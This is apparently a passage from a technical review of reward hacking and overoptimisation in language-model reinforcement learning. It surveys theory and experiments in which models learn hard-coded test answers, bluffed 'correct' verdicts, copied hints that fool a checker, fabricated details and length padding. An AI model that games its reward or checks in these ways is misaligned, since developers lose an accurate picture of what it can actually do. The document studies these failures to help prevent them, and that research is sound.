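The covariance among honest outputs is positive when better attempts score higher, and selecting the higher-scoring ones then makes the model better at the task. The covariance among hacks is usually close to zero or negative, because selecting the highest-scoring hacks mostly makes the model better at hacking. The last part, which contains the margin, determines whether the model learns to attempt the task at all. Its factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half of the outputs are hacks and falls to zero as either kind disappears.

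Wahi's five-output example shows how the balance shifts. Count the two overrated outputs, d and e, as hacks and the other three as honest, then tilt the model towards proxy A with strength $\lambda$:

| λ | Share of hacks | Margin | Quality difference | Part among honest | Part among hacks | Part between | Total covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | −0.66 | −0.06 | +0.102 | 0.000 | +0.001 | +0.103 |
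| 6 | 0.31 | −0.22 | +0.46 | +0.023 | −0.001 | −0.021 | +0.001 |
| 20 | 0.80 | −0.15 | +0.62 | 0.000 | −0.005 | −0.015 | −0.020 |

The margin is lowest before any optimisation, when half of all outputs are worthless attempts that make the average honest output slightly worse than the average hack. It does no harm at that point because hacks are rare and nearly all of the signal comes from differences among honest outputs. By $\lambda = 6$, selection has removed most of the worthless attempts, so those differences provide less signal, and the negative margin cancels what remains. Someone who tracked only the margin would see it improve from −0.66 to −0.15 and miss that true quality had gone from rising to falling.

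The factor $p(1-p)$ can also get very small in practice. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports 2 genuine solutions and 303 exploits, such as programs with hard-coded test answers, among the coding outputs that a reward model scored above 0.85. At those proportions $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0065, compared with a maximum of 0.25. Even a large positive margin would then give a weak training signal, because the model being trained hardly ever produces the outputs that training should reinforce.

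### Why the margin shrinks under search

More search shrinks the margin by finding better hacks, even though the scores of any given pair stay fixed. For example, suppose that exactly 95 per cent of $n$ draws are honest and 5 per cent are hacks, and that the proxy rewards of both kinds are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ such draws scores $k/(k+1)$ on average. In the last two columns of the table, honest rewards are capped, so they are spread between 0 and 0.9 instead.

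| Draws (n) | Best honest | Best hack | Margin | Margin with honest rewards up to 0.9 | Chance that a hack wins with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.355 | 15% |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.086 | −0.014 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.009 | −0.091 | over 99.9% |

Nineteen honest draws already come close to the maximum, so further search can't improve the best honest score much. The single hack among the first twenty draws is probably a poor one, so further search can improve the best hack score far more. For large $n$ the margin is roughly $19/n$.

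Without the cap, honest and hacked outputs have the same distribution of scores, so the overall winner is a hack 5 per cent of the time at any $n$, even when the margin between the best honest and best hacked outputs is close to zero. Only that margin shrinks, while the average margin $m$ is zero throughout. With the cap, the margin between the best outputs turns negative at about 170 draws, and by 2,000 draws a hack wins almost every time. In practice, such a cap can arise when a task is too hard for the model, for example, or when a test suite has a faulty test that no correct program can pass.

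### How quickly hacks spread

Adding up the changes in probability of all hacks under exponential tilting gives $dp/d\lambda = -p(1-p)\,m$, or equivalently

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -m.$$

The quantity on the left is the growth rate of the log-odds of hacking. If hacks outscore honest outputs by 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.1 per unit of $\lambda$. A hack that starts at 1 per cent of outputs has log-odds of −4.6, so it reaches 7 per cent at $\lambda = 20$, half of all outputs at $\lambda \approx 46$ and 99 per cent by $\lambda = 92$. An exploit can therefore look rare for much of a training run. Small advantages also matter if the KL penalty is weak. A penalty weight of 0.001 corresponds to $\lambda = 1{,}000$, at which the model would produce the hack more than half the time even if its advantage were only 0.005.

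Policy-gradient training doesn't follow this equation exactly, because it also depends on how often the model produces each output. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, an output's logit (the number that softmax turns into a probability) changes at the rate $\pi(y)A(y)$, its probability times its advantage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses this rate to work out which scoring errors matter.

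*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives an example with a best output of reward 1, a mediocre one of reward 0.8 and many bad ones of reward −1. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.01 for the best output, 0.2 for the mediocre one and 0.79 for the rest, the average reward is −0.62, so the advantages of the best and mediocre outputs are 1.62 and 1.42. But the mediocre output is twenty times more common, so its logit grows about 17.5 times faster. The model can end up producing the mediocre output almost every time, at which point the gradient nearly vanishes and training stalls. The paper proves that this stall can last arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

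The paper sorts reward errors by their effect on this process:

- An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is below the model's initial average, because the output then loses probability anyway. It is also harmless if the model almost never produces the output.
- An error can help if it gives a low score to a common, mediocre output, because the model then goes straight to the best one.
- An error does harm if it gives a bad output the highest score. It can also do harm by giving a common bad output a middling score, because training may stall there.

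A positive margin therefore doesn't always prevent long periods of hacking. If the output worth 0.8 is a hack and the output worth 1 is honest work, the model can still spend a very long time hacking, even though honest work gets 0.2 more reward. The reassurance about rare outputs also covers only a limited length of training, because the proof requires the output's initial probability to be exponentially smaller for longer training runs. It doesn't rule out the late takeovers that rare flaws cause under strong selection.

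An experiment with partial credit supports the point about mediocre outputs. Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to satisfy two formatting constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, a model given half credit for each could learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. The theory has been less useful for choosing reward models. An accuracy measure that ignores rankings that are harmless according to the theory usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4.

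Hacks can spread even when they pay no more than correct answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study checkers that give every accepted answer a reward of 1, whether it is correct or a hack, and every rejected answer 0. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic checker.) Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, and let $q$ be the share of hacks among accepted answers. The log-odds of hacks against correct answers grow when

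$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The first term, called leakage, is positive when the updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. The second, called hack bias, reflects the larger contribution that common hacks make to each update. With just three possible answers and a separate parameter for each, the left-hand side is $2q - 1$, so the more common kind of accepted answer becomes even more common relative to the other.

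Real models share parameters between answers, so hacks can also overtake honest answers after starting as a minority. In simulations, correctness improved when hacks started at 10 per cent of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30 per cent, and fell throughout when they started at half.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits by given rules, with a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The model's fine-tuning examples contained equal numbers of correct answers and hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Copying the hint is probably easier to learn than applying the rules, although the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

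### What GRPO does with a small margin

Suppose a GRPO group of $G$ outputs contains $k$ honest ones with equal scores and $G-k$ hacks that all score $m$ lower. The standard deviation is $|m|\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and GRPO's division by it cancels the size of the margin:

$$A_{\text{honest}} = \operatorname{sign}(m)\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{hacked}} = -\operatorname{sign}(m)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

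With four outputs of each kind, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the margin is 0.5 or 0.0005. If it slips from +0.0005 to −0.0005, the push reverses at full strength. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the same result for a group of eight in which one output scores a tiny amount above seven equal ones. That output gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, exactly as if it had succeeded completely and the others had failed. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger.)

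When the margin is small, noise can decide which way the model moves. Suppose an honest output deserves 0.02 more than a hack, but each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The hack scores higher in 39 per cent of such pairs, and each of these mistakes pushes the model as hard as a correct comparison does. With a margin of 0.45, this almost never happens. A margin of 0.02 is realistic, since Beigi and colleagues measured that margin between high-scoring genuine and exploitative answers before they widened it by cutting the reward of suspected exploits. Random noise averages out over many groups, and the honest output still wins more often, but a consistent scoring bias towards the hack can permanently reverse the push if it is even slightly larger than the margin.

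Several studies suggest leaving out the division when scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved both the quality and the variety of outputs under a learned reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division. It notes that with the division, groups scoring 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 get similar advantages, although the first group's spread is ten times as wide. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that with the division, a lower bound on the gradient estimate's error is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

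Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the margin completely only if all honest outputs get one score and all hacked outputs get another. If honest scores vary widely, the standard deviation stays large, and a small margin stays small after the division.

Unreliable pass-or-fail checkers are a common case of this. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a checker that accepts correct answers at one rate (TPR) and wrong answers at another (FPR). The average reward margin between correct and wrong answers is $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, gives the advantage gap, $J/\sigma$. If half of the answers are wrong, a perfect checker produces a gap of 2, while a checker that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones produces a gap of 0.28.

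In their model, wrong answers die out whenever $J$ is positive and take over whenever it is negative. Noise therefore changes only the speed of learning, unless it flips the sign of $J$. Experiments on Python tasks with artificial noise showed the same reversal at $J = 0$. The correct answers compete separately among themselves, and the approach that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others.

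This result assumes fixed error rates, but a model that learns to exploit a checker raises the rate at which wrong answers pass. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies on imperfect checkers, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on weak test suites that had natural gaps. On average, these suites still separated right from wrong, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common in any of the three model families. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in a predictable set of tasks.

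*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial failures to a saturated group, where all outputs score alike and so have zero advantage. The failures make the original outputs' advantages positive, and adding more failures makes them larger, but the paper reports that larger advantages did not improve performance. Adding failures also can't favour honest outputs over hacks, because it raises the advantages of both equally.

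Hacks gain the largest advantage on hard prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, calculate that a hack's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one of 16 outputs to pass, 0.97 if eight pass, and 0.25 if fifteen pass. On a hard prompt, the hack is mostly compared with honest attempts that fail, so giving a correct solution the same reward as the hack does little to stop training from reinforcing the hack.

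Li and colleagues also tested whether this push predicts the outcome of training. They took a fixed set of outputs from each run's starting state and added up the advantages that hacks received under various schemes for checking and penalising hacks. The sign of the total correctly predicted whether training would suppress hacking in 33 of 39 runs. The size of the total was less informative, because a scheme that improved it did worse in training.

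### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Without the division, the size of score differences affects how fast a model learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning is slow when the proxy reward has low variance over the model's own outputs. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. This bound applies to both the proxy reward and true quality, even if the proxy ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

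One experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on several proxy rewards, using another reward model's score as a stand-in for true quality. One proxy was that same score with its values squeezed together, which kept the ranking perfect but reduced the variance to 0.111. Training on it raised true quality more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, including one with a variance of 0.630 that ranked only 66 per cent of the model's output pairs correctly.

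After one pass through the training data, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in true quality. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with the gain in true quality, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward functions. True quality also levelled off sooner under the learned proxies, and could fall with longer training.

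A model learns quickly when reward variance is high, but it doesn't necessarily learn the right thing. Variance splits in the same way as the covariance, and the margin contributes $p(1-p)m^2$. A margin of −0.5 therefore adds as much variance as one of +0.5, although it speeds up learning to hack. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the highest true quality.

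*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) combines strength and direction in an exact formula for training that imitates a model's successful outputs. To find what fraction of the true goal's improvement a proxy gives, the formula multiplies the ratio of the proxy's signal strength to the true goal's by the correlation between their advantages. For example, a proxy with twice the true goal's signal strength and a correlation of 0.4 gives 80 per cent of the improvement, while a proxy with a negative correlation gives no improvement at any strength.

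### Predicting when training teaches bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use the margin to predict the outcome of training before it starts. In one of their tasks, a model must say whether a program is correct. If it answers that the program is buggy, it must also give an input, and it earns $r$ if the program fails on that input. If it answers that the program is correct, which is a bluff when the program is buggy, it earns $b$ without any check.

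If a fraction $v$ of the model's attempts to show a bug succeed, an honest verdict on a buggy program earns $vr$ on average. The margin is therefore $vr - b$. Let $h$ be the probability of an honest verdict. In a GRPO group of $n$ answers, without division by the standard deviation, the expected push towards honesty is

$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(vr - b).$$

This has the same form as the part of the covariance between honest and hacked outputs. Training favours honesty when $vr/b > 1$. One of the coding models started with a success rate of 0.735 and $b$ was 0.3, so a working counterexample had to earn a reward of more than about 0.41.

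They compared this prediction with training runs in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, two coding models and school maths problems on which the model could earn a safe reward by answering "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gave honest verdicts at most 20 per cent of the time. No run with a starting ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs that started below 1 also avoided collapse, because practice raised the success rate during training.

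To test that explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. At a starting ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, honesty fell at first in all four checker runs but recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. It collapsed in all four lottery runs. Under the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Under the lottery, better attempts did not increase the reward. Honesty therefore survives below the threshold only if attempts improve before bluffs displace them.

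They also fitted a model of this race and recorded its predictions for runs on harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92 before those runs finished. The model gave each run with the checker a 4 to 13 per cent chance of recovering and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. All three lottery runs collapsed, and none of the three runs with the checker recovered, although they ended at 20 to 47 per cent honest.

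The simple threshold leaves out the programs that are correct. Training on them reinforces the verdict "correct", which makes the model more likely to give that verdict dishonestly on buggy programs. The condition for honesty to rise at a given step is therefore closer to $vr/b > 1 + \kappa$, where $v$ gives more weight to programs on which the model still varies its verdict, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from the correct programs. This pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on the right answer for them. In one coding model at a ratio of 1.25, the share of honest verdicts on buggy programs fell from 66 per cent to nearly zero, and had recovered to only 39 per cent by step 100.

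Rewarding honest verdicts too heavily also does damage, so a larger margin is not always better, even when it favours the right behaviour on the outputs it compares. At a ratio of 2, both coding models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At 3, they did so only 45 and 52 per cent of the time, down from 80 and 74 per cent, because they had started calling correct programs buggy. The limit estimated from measurements of the two models before training was about 2.2.

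A generous reward can still be useful early in training. For the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward function that rewarded only valid proofs, then switched to the reward values under which the untrained model had fallen to between 4 and 15 per cent honest. The trained model stayed at least 67 per cent honest in all three runs.

The exact threshold is less well supported than the mechanism. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, every coding run used a single random seed, and the results for both coding models narrow the threshold only to between 0.95 and 2. The threshold might also be different under standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. For the easier logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division would move it from about 1 to 0.77, where a successful attempt earns the same reward as a bluff. Just above that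 point, a group in which every attempt succeeds has a tiny positive margin, which the division turns into a strong push towards honesty. They have not tested this prediction in training.

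## Experiments that use a second reward model as the true goal

To find out which curve true quality follows under real optimisation, researchers have to measure it repeatedly, and paying people to judge that many outputs is expensive. Most controlled experiments therefore replace human judges with a reward model, called the gold model, and treat its score as true quality. The experimenter samples pairs of outputs from a language model, labels the one with the higher gold score as better, and trains another reward model, called the proxy, on these labels. The experimenter then optimises a policy against the proxy alone while recording the gold score. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model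 to capture fully.

### The original scaling curves

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and always marked the output with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no noise. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that answered written instructions. They optimised it separately with best-of-n and PPO.

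They measured optimisation pressure as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting gold score to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The $\alpha$ term drives the early rise and the $\beta$ term drives the later fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the gold score well for up to 60,000 draws. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the origin because its slope there is infinite.

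To find the peak for best-of-n, set the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero. This gives $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as $\alpha/2\beta$, which is actually its location.) With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve looks like this:

| Draws (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
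| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first eight draws bring more than two thirds of the available gain in gold score, and the peak is so flat that stopping at 100 draws loses very little. Going past the peak with best-of-n also reduces the score only slowly, and it would return to zero only at a KL divergence of 25, or about 200 billion draws.

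Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences. Its gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.48 at a KL divergence of about 55, and the whole gain is lost by a divergence of about 400.

Larger proxies gave better results. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gold score to about 3.0 and moves the peak to a divergence of about 400. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size.

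Increasing the policy's size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

For a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the same gold score, so the extra proxy reward was all error. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

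They also used their formula to predict what happens if developers retrain the proxy on fresh comparisons during optimisation. If the coefficients stay the same and a total distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal rounds, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$, so each extra round adds less. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated rounds with a gold model and found that overoptimisation diminished from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three.

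### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods train directly on preference pairs, without a proxy reward model, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They still define an implicit reward, $b \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $b$ is the weight of the KL penalty.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods also overoptimise. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty weights. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

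This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as theirs, so the data support a rise and fall but not one particular formula for it.

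Rafailov and colleagues blame the training objective, because very different models can minimise it. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison that favours the first over the second and another that favours the reverse. If the starting model produces all three equally often, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. This is true of a model that gives each of them a probability of one half, but also of one that almost always gives the third answer, which appears in no comparison. In a toy environment with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

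The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger proxy, and larger proxies helped in the earlier experiments. This result therefore need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters.

A developer could not have spotted the decline from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both.

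### How the peak grows with the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that training the proxy reward models on more comparisons improved the gold score, but found no simple formula for the improvement. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. For every proxy, they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the number of draws at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score. That peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons.

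The formula comes from a simple model of selection. Suppose gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so the most a policy can do is find the best of these. The best of $N$ normal draws beats the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Staying within a KL divergence of $K$ from the starting model imposes another limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together they give

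$$\text{gain in gold score} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, the ceiling rises from 3.8 with 600 comparisons to 5.2 with 300,000, an increase of little more than a third for 500 times as much data.

The formula also suggests how hard to optimise, since a KL divergence much larger than $\log(pM)$ can't raise the ceiling any further. It doesn't quite settle how many draws to use, because the ceiling depends on $M$ but the best gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable depends on $\sqrt{M}$. Doubling the data might therefore justify twice as many draws or only about 40 per cent more.

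The experiments clearly rule out faster growth. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart over this range because curves drawn through the same endpoints never differ by more than about 4 per cent of the total rise. With noiseless labels, tests on the two larger proxies did favour $\sqrt{\log M}$.

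The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, and when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. They did not train any policies or use human labels. They stopped at 8,192 draws, a KL divergence of about 8, so they would have underestimated the peak for any proxy whose gold score was still rising at that point.

Their theory covers a different part of the curve from Gao and colleagues' formulas. The proxy in their proof scores each response by its expected gold score given the data. Optimising this proxy harder can stop raising the expected gold score but never lowers it. The theory therefore explains why limited data restricts the gain, but not why the gold score falls after its peak.

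### Does cautious offline training backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that starting with a more cautiously trained policy makes overoptimisation worse, although a developer might expect it to help if overoptimisation grows with distance from the starting model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three penalty weights, 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where a higher weight keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models. They measured true quality as the share of school maths problems answered correctly, which they checked automatically.

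The measure of damage divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up the positive differences over training. The damage was 31.1 at the lowest penalty weight, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, the reward models disagree more about this narrow set of answers, and further training then exploits the disagreement, because an answer can get a high average score by fooling some of the three reward models.

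The measurements support only part of this explanation. Disagreement rose with the penalty weight, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the three models had almost identical entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, before the second stage (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative model's outputs became slightly more varied during that stage. The first step of the explanation also has a mathematical problem. Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy falls as the penalty weight rises, but the proof in their appendix derives the opposite.

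The damage figures are doubtful. For the least conservative model, the difference between the two ratios fell as low as −3 million. This would happen if the first accuracy measurement was zero, because the calculation would then divide later accuracies by a constant of about $10^{-7}$. Any later correct answer would make the difference hugely negative, and the measure would show no damage regardless of the proxy's value. That could explain why this model appears to be the safest.

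The penalty weight also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offline training. With only three conditions, the perfect rank correlation is weak evidence, because three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The power law that Sahoo and colleagues fit has three parameters, so it passes through the three points automatically. Cautious offline training may backfire, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

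### What the gold score can miss

A gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws it chose "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws it chose a description of a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000 it chose a description of a pothole (0.55). The pothole answer therefore has a higher gold score than the right answer, a sponge. The gold score for this riddle also rises, falls and then rises again as the number of draws increases. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can have more than one turning point.

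If the gold model and the proxy share a flaw, exploiting it raises both scores and looks like real progress, so gold-model experiments can understate overoptimisation. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They averaged the scores of two gold models built on different model families (correlation 0.925) and compared the result with the verdicts of AI judges from two other families. The judges agreed with the gold score on about 85 to 87 per cent of the pairs they decided. This makes a quirk of one model family less likely to explain the results, but all these models could still share a mistake that people would notice.

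Human evaluation has shown the same rise and fall. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), evaluators judged that ordinary PPO had improved by step 79 but had become much worse by step 158. Its proxy reward rose throughout.

Human disagreement is also missing from the original design, since a gold model always gives the same verdict on the same pair. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this matters by training proxies for a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of labels: one from crowdworkers, one from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and one from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. Inconsistency, measured as how often a new label differed from the majority of three others, was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy simulation and 0.10 for GPT-4.

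With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. With the consistent GPT-4 labels they did not fall, which would have led a developer to optimise for much too long. GPT-4 also judged the results in that case, so its preference for certain features could have hidden some of the damage. When people judged the finished models, the one trained on GPT-4 labels won 50 per cent of comparisons against a fixed reference model, up from 44 per cent before this training. The one trained on noisy simulated labels won 43 per cent.

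Inconsistent labels therefore probably make overoptimisation worse, but they aren't necessary for it, because Gao and colleagues found it with perfectly consistent ones.

### When the gold score levels off

Most gold-model experiments show a decline in true quality, and the decline also occurs with rewards other than learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubric scores and tested them on a different set of medical questions. True quality peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy kept rising to 72 per cent. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, the true reward looked flat during training, but accuracy on held-out questions fell.

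The gold score does not always fall, though. Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies from the Qwen and Llama families, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against proxies from both families. The proxy reward rose steadily for 600 steps, while the gold score levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. By then, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold score. With best-of-n, the gold score did not decline up to 256 draws.

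Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In single exploratory runs, the final decline was 0.067 with a penalty weight of 0.001 and at most 0.007 with weights of 0.01 and 0.05. This fits the earlier result that a penalty makes training settle sooner, and may partly explain why Gao and colleagues, who mostly used no penalty, saw larger declines. The proxy reward was still rising during the plateau, so the penalty hadn't simply stopped training.

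A flat average can also hide large changes in behaviour. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the models about 300 invented things, such as laws, novels and companies. An honest answer would say that the model can't verify them. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen policy made up details in 83 per cent of cases and the Llama policy in 95 per cent. After training against the Qwen proxy, they did so in 97 and 100 per cent. Policies trained against the Llama proxy made up details far less often, but they left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The prompts used for the gold curve rarely included questions about invented things.

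The differences in proxy reward between honest and hacked answers help explain these changes. On the untrained policies' answers, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, and training made fabrication more common. Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion earned about the same proxy reward as not agreeing, even though its gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 lower. This behaviour hardly changed during training.

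However, the margin between two kinds of answer doesn't always predict the outcome of training. The Llama proxy also scored the Llama policy's fabricated answers 0.56 higher than its honest expressions of uncertainty, yet training cut fabrication from 95 to 30 per cent. The policy had learned to deflect questions instead, and this margin doesn't include deflections.

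## Training experiments in which the reward rises and the task does not improve

A gold model can share the proxy's mistakes. When a program can check the answer, researchers can avoid this problem by leaving that check out of the reward and using it only to track true quality. In these experiments the proxy reward usually rises, while true quality may improve, stay flat or fall almost to zero.

### Legal essays without a verdict

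In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for 476 steps on 16 tasks from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. The proxy combined counts of citations (weight 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3), and did not measure correctness. Each count was expressed in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, up to a limit of three. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

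The model got the higher reward by writing until it reached the length limit. Its instructions were to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the software cut off outputs at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The average output grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 in the second half of training. On 320 held-out questions, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent.

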